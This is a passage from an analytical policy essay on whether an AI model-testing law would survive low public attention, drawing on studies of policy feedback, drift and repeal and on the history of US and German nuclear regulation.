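Veto points give much less protection against erosion. Congress has to approve most agencies' budgets every year, so a testing agency's supporters need to win repeatedly, while its opponents can succeed by keeping its money out of one bill. A president can also leave the agency's top posts empty without asking Congress. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, think scholars paid too little attention to these methods because they assumed that a programme was safe once it became law. That assumption goes back partly to Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, which found that when an agency closed, its programmes usually moved to another part of the bureaucracy.

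### Laws that create their own defenders

Policy feedback is the process by which a law creates groups and investments that later defend or attack it. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) reviews research on how this happens. A law can create an incentive to organise, as when Congress made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous and the veterans formed a movement to demand more. A law can also give a group resources. In Sweden, the government let unions run unemployment funds, which gave workers a reason to join and helped make the unions powerful.

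Opponents organise too. Pierson cites David Vogel's work on the environmental and safety laws of the late 1960s and early 1970s, which applied to many industries at once. Executives in those industries realised they had common interests and founded or revived national lobbies such as the Business Roundtable. The AI industry organised earlier, funding Leading the Future before Congress had passed any testing law.

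Pierson's review also treats regulatory capture as a kind of feedback, because a programme that depends on an industry's information and skilled people gives that industry influence over the programme. An agency that needed developers' engineers to explain each new model would give developers this influence from its first day.

Eric Patashnik's 2008 book *Reforms at Risk* is the best-known account of which reforms last. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, says the book is about reforms made for the general public, without support from powerful groups and often against politicians' own incentives. AI testing is largely this type of reform. According to Brown University, Patashnik argues that lasting reforms destroy the existing policy subsystem, the settled network of officials, legislators and companies that used to control the issue.

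Airline deregulation is one of his successful cases. Congress ended federal control of fares and routes in 1978 and closed the agency responsible in 1985. By then new airlines had entered the market, some old ones had failed, and others had rebuilt their networks around free pricing. Few surviving airlines would have gained from returning to the old system.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. But it left the tax committees and lobbyists in place, and any industry could still profit by getting its own tax break back. Patashnik and Zelizer point out that even George H. W. Bush, who was vice president when the law passed, pushed for new corporate tax breaks as president.

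An AI testing law would probably resemble the tax reform unless it changed how developers do business. It would create some defenders, such as outside auditors and developers' compliance staff, but they would be few, and some would depend on developers for their income. The law would be much more likely to last if insurers refused to cover a model that had not passed the tests, or if hospitals and banks refused to buy it. A developer would then lose customers by skipping the tests, even if the agency were weak.

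Rich supporters can't always protect a law. Ragusa thought that two 2022 laws, one subsidising clean energy and the other semiconductor factories, had a good chance of surviving the Republican Congress elected in 2024, because both sent billions of dollars to companies, many of them in Republican districts. Eighteen House Republicans had asked their leader not to repeal the energy credits too early. In July 2025, however, Congress passed a bill that ended or shortened many of the energy credits but increased the tax credit for chip factories. Companies benefited from both laws, but Republicans had made the energy law a symbol of what they opposed.

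Feedback can also turn people against a law. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, call this self-undermining feedback. If the AI tests held up a popular product for six months and prevented no visible disaster, voters would know about the delay but not the benefit. Patashnik and Weaver want policy analysts to consider such reactions before a law passes, and say analysts rarely do.

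### When opponents help to design the agency

Opponents who lack the votes to stop a bill often have enough to weaken it. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in a 1989 essay, *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, that many American agencies work badly because people who wanted them to fail helped design them. Supporters accept the damage because they would otherwise get no law.

Two of Moe's cases are from the early 1970s. Congress created an agency to write and enforce rules on workplace safety, but it gave appeals to a separate commission and research to an institute in a different department. Congress also created the Consumer Product Safety Commission and required it to invite outside groups, including manufacturers, to draft its standards. In 1981 Congress dropped that procedure but told the commission to rely on industry's voluntary standards where they were adequate. A law's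 original provisions can therefore weaken it over time without anyone having to win a later vote.

Supporters sometimes also make an agency rigid, writing detailed instructions and deadlines into the statute because a hostile president may one day run it. Other scholars call this "deck stacking" and think it lets the winners protect their policy after they lose power. Patashnik and Zelizer accept that it helps, but they think the theory exaggerates how much winners can control, since losers put their own terms into the same law and later coalitions can work around the design.

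### Drift

A detailed statute protects a policy from hostile officials but becomes outdated faster. Political scientists call this kind of ageing drift, an idea Jacob Hacker made standard with *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). He wanted to explain why American social programmes protected people less than they once had, although their opponents had repealed few of them. The programmes had not been updated as jobs, families and medical costs changed. A group that could never win a vote to cut a programme can cause drift deliberately by blocking every attempt to update it, and it needs only one veto point to do so.

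An AI law could drift within a few years. Suppose a testing law covers any model that takes at least 100 units of computing power to train, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability each year. A model as capable as those the law was written for would need 50 units after one year and 12.5 after three, so its developer would no longer have to test it. Letting an agency change the threshold would solve this, but an agency head who opposed the law could raise the threshold enough to exempt nearly every developer.

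Budgets drift too. If Congress gives the testing agency the same $100 million every year and prices rise by 3% a year, the money buys about a quarter less after ten years. If the number of models to test has also doubled, the agency can spend only 37% as much on each one, in real terms, as it could at the start, even though no legislator voted for a cut.

More public attention would not necessarily keep a law from being neglected. Mettler (2016), in *The Policyscape and the Challenges of Contemporary Politics to Policy Maintenance*, argues that policies need upkeep and that party conflict has left many without it for long periods. In a brief review of the policies connected with Americans' top 20 priorities, she found that more than half were overdue for maintenance, even though legislators had the most reason to act on these subjects.

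### What the survival studies found

Researchers who study how long laws last use a method from medicine. They follow a group of laws from enactment, as doctors follow patients after surgery, and estimate what raises or lowers the risk that a law will fail in each period.

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied how soon Congress amended significant laws. Laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified ones. The risk of amendment was higher when different parties had controlled the branches of government at enactment, or when the House and Senate had been ideologically far apart. This gives reason to doubt that a bipartisan AI law would last longer because it was a compromise. But they counted any major change to the original bargain, including changes that strengthened a law, so a law that was amended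 soon was not necessarily weakened.

In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003. They found that programmes became more vulnerable as the membership of Congress moved away from the coalition that had created them. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik cited their estimate that a programme has a 4% to 5% chance of changing substantially or ending in each of its first ten years.

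Ragusa's first study, published in 2010, covered the landmark laws that Congress passed between 1951 and 2006. He searched a legal database for later repeals of any of their provisions. His LegBranch article *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, written before that year's midterm elections, summarises the results. The risk of repeal rose for about ten years after a law passed and then fell steadily. The risk was 25% lower when the parties later divided power, and 20% lower when the party that had passed the law still controlled at least one chamber.

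He also found that laws passed under divided government were more durable in the long run, which seems to contradict Maltzman and Shipan. Both results could be right, because he counted repeals and they counted amendments. A compromise may contain awkward provisions that Congress soon has to revise, yet neither party may want to repeal a law it helped write.

A later paper, *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015), catalogued major repeals from 1877 to 2012. Repeals were most likely when the majority party was united and had recently regained power after a long time in the minority. Republicans in 1995 met both conditions. In the model, a one-standard-deviation rise in their unity, a fairly large increase, made repeal 208% more likely. When a party had controlled both chambers for the previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

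The studies count such different things that their results can't be combined into one survival rate. Ragusa's first study treats a law as repealed if it loses a single provision. Ragusa estimated a 52% chance that the Affordable Care Act would lose at least one in the next Congress if Republicans won only the House. He also estimated that the law had about 1,300 provisions, so if each had an equal and independent chance of repeal, any given provision's chance would be only about 1 in 1,800. Republicans did win only the House, and in 2011 Congress repealed a requirement for businesses to report more of their purchases to the tax authorities, which barely changed the rest of the law.

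Of these studies, only Ragusa's first clearly measures salience. It includes the share of people who named a subject in answer to Gallup's "most important problem" question, and he listed health care's low rank among the reasons repeal would be difficult. This is modest evidence that a law is safer when voters are thinking about something else. He called the measure imperfect. It also covers a whole subject, such as health care, so a person who named it might never have heard of the law in question.

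Neither Maltzman and Shipan nor Berry and colleagues base their explanation on public attention. Ragusa and Birkhead collected repeals from newspapers and history books and describe them as among the most salient disputes in national policy. Their method will miss repeals that nobody reported, which are the ones most relevant to an AI law that gets little public attention.

### How small risks add up

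Even a small risk to a law in each Congress adds up over time. Suppose a testing law faces a 10% chance of serious weakening in every two-year Congress, regardless of what happened in earlier ones. The probability that it gets through five Congresses without serious weakening is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the risk is 25%, the probability is about 24%.

| Risk of serious weakening in each Congress | Intact after 1 Congress | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
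|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 25% | 75% | 42% | 24% | 6% |

The 10% figure is an assumption, but it is close to the estimate for federal programmes, where a risk of 4% to 5% a year comes to about 8% to 10% per Congress. Some of the changes that Berry and colleagues counted may not have harmed the programme, however.

In practice the risk changes with age, and most of these researchers think that old laws are safer because groups have come to depend on them. A simpler explanation may be that weak laws tend to go first, leaving the strong ones. Suppose that half of 100 laws face a 30% risk in each Congress and half face 5%. In the first Congress the average risk is 17.5%. After five Congresses about 8 of the weak laws and 39 of the strong ones are left, so the average risk is about 9%, although no law has become safer. An AI law that had lasted ten years would be more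 likely to survive than a new one, though perhaps not because its age had protected it.

### The Office of Technology Assessment and the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its members on science and technology. A board with equal numbers from each party supervised it. By the mid-1990s it cost about $22 million a year, a tiny part of the federal budget, and had published hundreds of reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

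Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut government, and they wanted to start with Congress's own spending. Some Republicans defended the Office of Technology Assessment, and the House at one point voted to keep part of its work going. But the final spending bill paid only for closing the office, which shut in September 1995. There is little sign that voters noticed, and Republicans kept both chambers the next year. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, but the office has had no staff for three decades, and several attempts to restore its budget have failed.

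Legislators could easily cut the office to make a point about thrift, because it was obscure and nobody outside Congress depended on it. No powerful enemy stood to profit from its closure.

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act had the opposite problem. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for older people. The Act limited what they would have to pay for a serious illness and added cover for prescription drugs. The House passed it by 328 votes to 72 in 1988, with the support of AARP, the main lobby for older Americans. Beneficiaries were to pay for it themselves, and those with higher incomes owed a supplement of up to $800 each in the first year. Many of them already had similar cover from a former employer.

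According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, older people protested having to pay immediately for benefits that would come later. In August 1989, angry pensioners in Chicago surrounded the car of Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the House committee responsible for taxes. The House voted 360 to 66 for repeal that October, and Congress completed it the next month. Earlier health policy had helped AARP gain members and money, but AARP could not persuade its members to accept the cost.

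Voters' attention brought down this law because the people who noticed it felt they were losing by it. Medicare itself has been highly visible since 1965, and its popularity with beneficiaries has protected it. An AI testing law would not bill households, so a similar revolt is unlikely unless the tests visibly raised prices or blocked a product people wanted.

### The fragility argument

The argument that a law made while voters are inattentive will erode has four premises:

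1. Voters will not punish legislators who weaken the law.
2. The law's opponents have concentrated stakes and will keep working against it.
3. The attention of the staff and officials who made the law will fade.
4. Weakening the law is cheap.

Therefore the law will erode.

The main objection to premise 1 is that legislators fear latent opinion. But Arnold's theory implies that this fear protects a law less against quiet cuts than against a recorded vote to repeal it.

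Complying with a law can reduce its opponents' stakes, which Premise 2 assumes stay the same. Suppose a developer must spend $60 million on a testing system in the first year and $40 million a year to run it. Before the law takes effect, repeal would save the developer $100 million in the first year. Once the developer has built the system, repeal would save it only $40 million a year and would let new competitors avoid a cost it has already paid. A law is therefore especially vulnerable to repeal before it takes effect, and every delay prolongs that period.

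One objection to premise 3 is that a law can create people whose job is to keep paying attention, such as the agency's staff. But Peters and Hogwood found that governments often replace agencies. The staff could also end up protecting their jobs rather than keeping the tests strict.

The obvious objection to premise 4 is that veto points make repeal difficult, as Republicans found when they spent years trying to repeal the Affordable Care Act. But veto points do much less to prevent delay, lax enforcement or budget cuts, and they make drift worse. The fragility argument is therefore much stronger as a prediction of erosion than of repeal.

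All four premises are plausible, but an argument that needs all of them is weaker than it looks. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, all four would be true only 41% of the time. A law can still erode if one of the premises is false. The Office of Technology Assessment, for example, lost its budget though none of its opponents had a large financial stake.

### The argument that ignored laws are safe

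The opposing argument is that a law is more likely to last if voters ignore it, because a politician who attacks it wins no votes and loses time that could go to something voters care about. Pralle, in *The Social Construction of Policy Success and Failure*, says three things shape politicians' incentives to present a policy as a success or a failure: its salience, its popularity and whether they supported it. Politicians have little reason to present an obscure law as either.

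The best evidence for this view comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who studied more than 800 state policies that had gone to close referendums since 1900. His paper *How long do policy changes matter* compares policies that passed with policies that failed, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Chance largely decides votes that close, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. The difference was similar across topics and for policies of the left and the right.

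Freitas-Groff concludes that policies last because their salience declines. Interest in a subject is unusually high when it reaches the ballot and then returns to normal. He found no evidence that policies built their own support over time, which counts against theories of policy feedback. Policies persisted less if they affected more people directly or had received more news coverage before the election season. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), many policies are in place, or not, "for reasons unrelated to the electorate's current preferences."

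His results look far more optimistic than those of Berry and colleagues. A policy with an 80% chance of being in place after 100 years has an average risk of ending of about 0.2% a year, roughly a twentieth of the risk they estimated for young federal programmes. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counts. Freitas-Groff counts a policy as surviving if some version of it is still in place, so a testing law with a tiny budget and a late deadline would count. He also found signs that policies persisted less when legislators could adjust them by degrees. In Congress, for example, proposals that failed often passed later in a weaker form. Budgets, thresholds and reporting deadlines are all easy to adjust in this way.

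The rival argument also assumes that nobody gains by attacking an ignored law. That is reasonable for an old rule whose opponents have adapted or disappeared, but AI developers would notice a testing law every time they released a model. Voters may also stop ignoring AI. Most of the policies in Freitas-Groff's study reached the ballot when interest was high and then benefited as it fell. He found that policies were less persistent if they could be expected to attract more interest after the vote. An AI safety law passed while voters rank the subject near the bottom could easily be one of those.

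## Nuclear regulation: a specialist system that lost and regained its quiet

Public attention to American nuclear safety law was low, then intense, then low again, which makes it a good test of the fragility argument that laws erode when voters aren't watching them. Congress has kept the main statute, the Atomic Energy Act, since 1954, but how strictly regulators apply it has changed several times, often without a vote in Congress.

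### How specialists kept control

The first Atomic Energy Act, in 1946, gave the federal government a near monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly to protect weapons secrets. It created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run the programme and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both chambers of Congress, to oversee it. All nuclear bills went to the Joint Committee, which also saw secret information that other legislators did not. A member of Congress who doubted the AEC's judgement on safety had no other committee to turn to and little information to support a challenge.

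The 1954 Act let private companies build reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000) says the Act left the AEC with three jobs: making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from it. Officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would take the lead, so promotion seemed the most urgent. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, called "unnecessary regulation" the great hazard facing the new industry.

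In 1956, a group of utilities wanted to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of Detroit. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run safely there. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC then granted the permit by three votes to one and refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan. An accident later melted part of the reactor's fuel but released no radiation (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026, *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*).

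Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, responded with three amendments. They gave the advisory committee a permanent place in law, made its reports on licences public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three, but Anderson had attached them to a bill that the industry badly wanted.

That bill became the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers would cover a reactor for only $60 million, far less than a serious accident might cost, and General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government helped. The Act added $500 million of government cover and limited companies' liability, which moved most of the cost of a very large accident from the industry to taxpayers and victims. According to Walker, Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily because nobody could reliably estimate the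 damage.

In Wilson's terms this was client politics, and Congress has renewed the Act several times, most recently in 2024. But the quiet process also produced the public hearings and published reports, because one well-placed specialist wanted them. Opponents of nuclear power later made good use of both.

### How the monopoly broke

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call an arrangement like this one a "policy monopoly", in which a small set of institutions controls an issue and a favourable public image of it discourages outsiders from interfering. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their book on the subject, they argue that industries build such monopolies during waves of public enthusiasm. The monopolies can last for decades and then collapse quickly, when the public image changes and opponents find other institutions willing to hear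 them.

The AEC first came under strain from the growth in reactor orders. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967, many of them several times larger than any in operation. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half, while its caseload grew roughly sixfold. Licensing slowed, which angered utilities, and the larger designs raised safety questions that the staff could not yet answer.

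One of these questions was whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating reactor core. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested a small model, and about 90% of the water ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even from the Joint Committee, while it rushed out temporary rules. When the results became known, critics had evidence that the AEC was putting promoting nuclear power ahead of safety, and the agency had to hold hearings that took up 135 days.

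Opponents also found other places to make their case. In 1969, Minnesota limited one plant's radioactive releases to about 3% of what the AEC allowed. Two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory argued that the federal limits could cause thousands of extra cancers a year. Most radiation experts thought this estimate was greatly exaggerated, and the AEC rejected it. But in June 1971, partly to reassure the public, the AEC proposed design targets that would cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100. Public attention had helped produce a stricter proposal even though the AEC thought the evidence for it was weak.

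The AEC's most damaging defeat came in court. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to discuss environmental issues at licence hearings only if someone raised them. Environmental groups sued over two reactors under construction at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. On 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's reading of the law "makes a mockery of the Act."

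The AEC did not appeal. Longstreth and colleagues estimate that the ruling delayed pending licensing decisions by about two years. The ruling was based on a general environmental law, passed near the peak of public concern about pollution, so the Joint Committee's control of nuclear bills had not protected the industry from it.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Baumgartner and Jones classified magazine articles as favourable or unfavourable to nuclear power and counted congressional hearings. They found that coverage was mostly favourable until the late 1960s and mostly unfavourable afterwards, so the press had turned against nuclear power about a decade before Three Mile Island. Hearings also became more frequent and spread to many other committees. These counts can't show whether the coverage changed people's minds or reported that they had already changed.

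Baumgartner and Jones call the result "subsystem collapse". The blog post *Subsystem collapse* quotes a definition of it as a reorganisation that lets interests unsympathetic to an industry "intrude in the policy process in critical ways." Two such reorganisations followed Calvert Cliffs. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) reports that the Energy Reorganization Act, signed by President Ford on 11 October 1974, split the AEC into an energy research agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened on 19 January 1975. In 1977 Congress abolished the Joint Committee and divided its work among other committees.

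The AEC was split partly because of public distrust. Critics said that letting it regulate the industry it promoted was like letting a fox guard a henhouse. President Nixon had also asked for a new agency after the 1973 oil embargo, hoping it would license plants faster.

### Opinion before and after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and some residents left the area. Public opinion changed surprisingly little at first. A Harris poll from October 1978 had already found that people opposed a nuclear plant in their own community by 56% to 35%, a sharp reversal of earlier results. CBS News and the New York Times got almost the same answers when they repeated the question just after the accident, according to *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, an article in Resources. The article's abstract,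 which summarises more than 40 polls, concludes that support for nuclear power did not erode after the accident.

Opinion did shift somewhat on other questions. In a poll reported in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 42% said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and the same share said it had made no difference. Only 23% wanted to close every plant.

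The larger change in public opinion took years. Rosa, a researcher cited in IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, tracked answers from 1975 onwards to a question about building new plants. Support was strong until the late 1970s, opinion was about evenly divided after Three Mile Island, and opposition grew in the early 1980s. The article attributes much of that growth to the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe and very little to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* gives Chernobyl a much larger role. Both accounts describe growing opposition, and by March 1999, 60% of Americans opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour.

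People viewed existing nuclear plants more favorably than new ones. In a 1999 Associated Press poll, 45% supported using nuclear energy to make electricity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*. In March 2019, Gallup found the public split 49% to 49%.

These polls show a gap between the positions of the public and the specialists, though they did not measure salience. A 1983 survey, *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak*, found that most regulators, congressional leaders, outside experts and financiers still supported nuclear energy, although public opinion had soured. AI is different because most voters and most congressional aides both want regulation.

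The accident changed enforcement much faster than it changed opinion. President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry, which criticised the NRC for putting licensing ahead of safety. The NRC tightened its requirements for operators, began stationing two inspectors at every plant and stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980. By 1987 it was issuing eight times as many fines as in 1978. Officials did this without a new founding statute, using powers Congress had given them when nuclear power drew less public attention.

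### Costs and falling demand

The American nuclear power industry was in trouble before the Three Mile Island accident, so public attention to the accident alone does not explain why the industry stopped growing. Utilities placed their last orders in 1978, and by then they had cancelled dozens of earlier ones. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

Slower growth in demand explains much of this. In the 1960s Americans' use of electricity grew by roughly 7% a year, doubling about every ten years. A utility that expected this to continue would plan to double its supply in a decade. If growth fell to 3%, about the average between 1973 and 1979, demand would rise by only 34%, and the utility would need about a third of the extra capacity it had planned. Borrowing and labour also became more expensive in the 1970s, which hurt nuclear plants most because so much of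 their cost comes before they sell any electricity.

Public attention added to these costs, so the two causes can't be completely separated. Contested hearings and new safety rules delayed construction, and utilities paid interest on their loans throughout. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence, while the second took thirteen, from 1974 to 1987.

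The causes are easier to tell apart in the 2000s, when nuclear power had government support and relatively little public opposition. Congress offered loan guarantees and tax incentives in 2005, and by 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors. Only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, have gone into operation. A recession had reduced demand, and cheap natural gas made nuclear plants look like a poor investment. The Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 also renewed safety concerns, but gas prices had already fallen. Costs and weak demand were evidently enough to stop most projects even without a hostile public.

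Opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s were attacking an industry that was already losing customers. They might have achieved much less against another technology with fast-growing sales.

### The NRC out of public view

As construction ended, nuclear regulation gradually became a subject for specialists again, though the industry kept up its interest. Plant operators complained throughout the 1980s and 1990s that NRC inspectors were demanding things the rules did not require. In a 1994 survey funded by several utilities, 41% of plant employees reported that the NRC had retaliated when they refused its requests. Others thought the NRC was too lenient, including Congress's auditors, who criticised it in 1997 for tolerating safety problems and declining performance at some plants.

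The industry's complaints led to a confrontation at a Senate hearing in July 1998. The head of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, described nearly 20 years of failed attempts at reform. Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it adopted rules based on risk and measured results. The NRC's chair, Shirley Jackson, replied that the agency was already developing them.

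According to Longstreth and colleagues, the hearing marked the start of what became known as the NRC's "near-death experience". Under a 1990 law the NRC collected at least 90% of its budget in fees, mostly from the companies it regulated, so a smaller budget would have saved money mainly for those companies. Congress never had to cut the budget. The NRC suspended its existing oversight programme and in 2000 introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, which grades problems at a plant by how much they matter to safety.

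It is debatable whether the new process weakened the law. A former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, praised the process. Inspectors who spend less time on trivial paperwork may find more of the serious problems. But one senator's threat, made at a hearing most voters never heard about, was enough to change the system.

### The ADVANCE Act and the 2025 order

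By the 2020s both parties supported nuclear power, Republicans partly for energy security and Democrats partly because it produces little carbon dioxide. Demand for electricity was also rising again, with data centres among the causes. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to regulate in a way that does not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy, and lowered the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for the NRC's time. Congress passed the Act by very large majorities as part of a bill about grants for fire services.

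In January 2025 the NRC adopted a new mission statement that commits the agency to protecting the public by "enabling the safe and secure use" of nuclear technology. The old statement had described licensing and regulation. The change partly reverses the lesson Congress drew in 1974, that a nuclear regulator should not also promote the industry, although the NRC still has no duty to promote nuclear power, unlike the AEC.

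President Trump went much further on 23 May 2025. In Executive Order 14300, he accused the NRC of "trying to insulate Americans from the most remote risks" and told it to revise all its regulations within 18 months, set deadlines for licensing decisions and cut staff outside reactor licensing. The administration dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, and placed staff from its cost-cutting office at the NRC. Another order put the NRC's rules under White House review, which stopped the agency from sharing early drafts with the public. People now have 30 days to comment on a proposal.

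The NRC has since started more than 25 sets of rule changes. The largest appeared in July 2026 and ran to 553 pages (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). At the same time, the NRC proposed graded rules to replace the requirement that operators keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limits.

The first major reactor rule under the order became final in October. It lets companies use results from government demonstration reactors when they apply for commercial licences, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026). Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how their design differs from the demonstration. The NRC's text, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, describes the rule as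 providing an additional way to show that a reactor's safety functions work.

In November the NRC announced that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose warning the AEC had overruled in 1956, would concentrate on new designs and other important safety issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes this as a direct final rule, which an agency can issue without first proposing it for comment. The committee's chairman welcomed the change. There is a reasonable case for it, because reviewing another copy of a familiar reactor takes time the experts could spend on an unfamiliar one.

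The results so far are mixed. The NRC finished its technical review of a new reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in 18 months, nine months early. Faster reviews are not necessarily worse. But Longstreth and colleagues, who want more reactors, warn that if the changes go too far, the NRC could lose its reputation for independence and the public could react against them. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who supports nuclear power, has made a similar complaint about Hanson's dismissal.

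Voters have had little part in any of this, and hardly anyone names energy as the country's most important problem.

### Germany's four decisions

German voters paid far more attention to nuclear power, and their laws changed more often. Three Mile Island had very little effect on West German opinion, according to Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*, but opponents of nuclear power had already formed a large protest movement. In 1980 some of them helped found the Green Party, which entered the national government in 1998 as the junior partner of the Social Democrats.

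| Year | What the German government did | When the last reactor was then due to close |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Banned new plants and gave each reactor a fixed amount of electricity it could still produce | About 2022 |
| 2010 | Extended reactors' lives by 8 or 14 years, depending on their age | About 2036 |
| 2011 | Cancelled the extension and set fixed closing dates | End of 2022 |
| 2022 | Let the last three reactors run through the winter | April 2023 |

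Although the 2002 law followed an agreement with the utilities, a coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats that took office under Angela Merkel in 2009 extended the reactors' lives the next year. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima accident. Within days Merkel suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors to close for three months. Later that month the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg to lead the state's government for the first time, after almost six decades of government by Merkel's party. In June the national parliament voted 513 to 79 to end nuclear power by the end of 2022.

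This time the decision held for more than a decade, even after Russia cut gas supplies in 2022. Parliament gave the last three reactors an extra three and a half months, and they closed on 15 April 2023. A poll for the broadcaster ARD that month found 59% of Germans thought closing them was wrong. By then the operators had spent years planning for closure and had not ordered fuel or trained staff to keep the reactors running. Dismantling has since made restarting them much harder. The policy outlasted the public opinion that produced it because companies had reorganised around it, as American airlines did after deregulation.

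High salience therefore did not make the 2002 law last. It gave the parties a reason to treat nuclear power as part of their identity, and the law changed when the government did. However, the comparison with the United States does not isolate the effect of salience, because a German coalition with a majority can usually pass a law much more easily than an American president can. The United States might have had fewer reversals even if its voters had cared as much as Germany's.

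### What the record says about the fragility argument

The nuclear case best supports the premise that weakening a law takes little effort. A budget threat changed the NRC's oversight in 1998, and an executive order started a revision of its rules in 2025. Changes to the statute have been slower. Anderson's amendment still requires a hearing even on applications that nobody contests. Longstreth and colleagues and several former commissioners want to end this requirement, but a bill to do so was still pending in Congress in July 2026.

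The premise that opponents keep working against a law is also largely right, but their aims changed as they adapted. The Nuclear Energy Institute wants to keep the "as low as reasonably achievable" rule for existing plants and remove it for new ones. Existing operators have already paid to comply, so they have less to gain from removing the rule than companies that want to build new reactors, which are now among those pressing for change.

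Specialists stayed interested, contrary to the argument's third premise. The advisory committee has roots in 1947 and still meets, and the NRC has had inspectors at every plant for more than four decades. Their attention did not guarantee strict rules, because their goals could change. The AEC's experts moved money from safety research on existing reactor types to a new type of reactor they hoped to promote. An AI testing agency could likewise keep its staff and expertise while its leaders decided that its main purpose was to help companies release models.

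Voters had little power to punish before the late 1960s, and they have little again now. But the industry has never entirely stopped fearing them, because everyone in it knows what another accident could do to it. A pro-nuclear group that argues for caution on these grounds is responding to latent public opinion. This fear gives operators a reason to support some regulation, but it does less to stop small changes whose effects might not appear for 20 years.

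The evidence fits the narrower version of the fragility argument, which predicts erosion rather than repeal. But it also raises a problem for that version. The AEC's rules were weakest in some respects at the beginning and became stricter when the public paid attention, and some of the later loosening removed requirements that did little for safety. Judging whether a law has eroded requires knowing how much protection it gave at first, as well as how many of its rules remain.

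### Where AI differs from nuclear power

The federal government controlled nuclear technology before any company did. Even after 1954 it still owned reactor fuel, so a utility could not begin without its permission. The Price-Anderson Act gave companies a reason to accept regulation because it covered the plants the AEC licensed. AI companies built their most capable models with private money and released them before Congress had passed any general testing law. A new AI agency would have to impose conditions on firms that already have customers, and it would have much less to offer in return.

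Reactors are also few and impossible to hide. The United States has fewer than 100, so the NRC can keep inspectors at every plant. Once a developer releases an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can copy the model and run it on rented computers in another country. Inspectors could visit the few companies that train the largest models, but they could not track every copy. AI rules would also have to change much more often than nuclear rules, because a reactor design can stay in use for 40 years, while a leading AI model may be out of date within a year.

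AI accidents are also harder to see than nuclear ones. Three Mile Island happened at a known place, and people nearby could tell they were in danger. The AI break-ins disclosed in the summer of 2026 happened inside companies' computer systems, and hardly anyone named technology as the country's biggest problem afterwards. Three Mile Island did not change many minds in its first weeks either, but it led to stricter enforcement through Carter's inquiry and an existing regulator. After an AI accident, much would depend on whether an agency with similar powers already existed.

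## Biotechnology regulation: expert rules in America, public revolt in Europe

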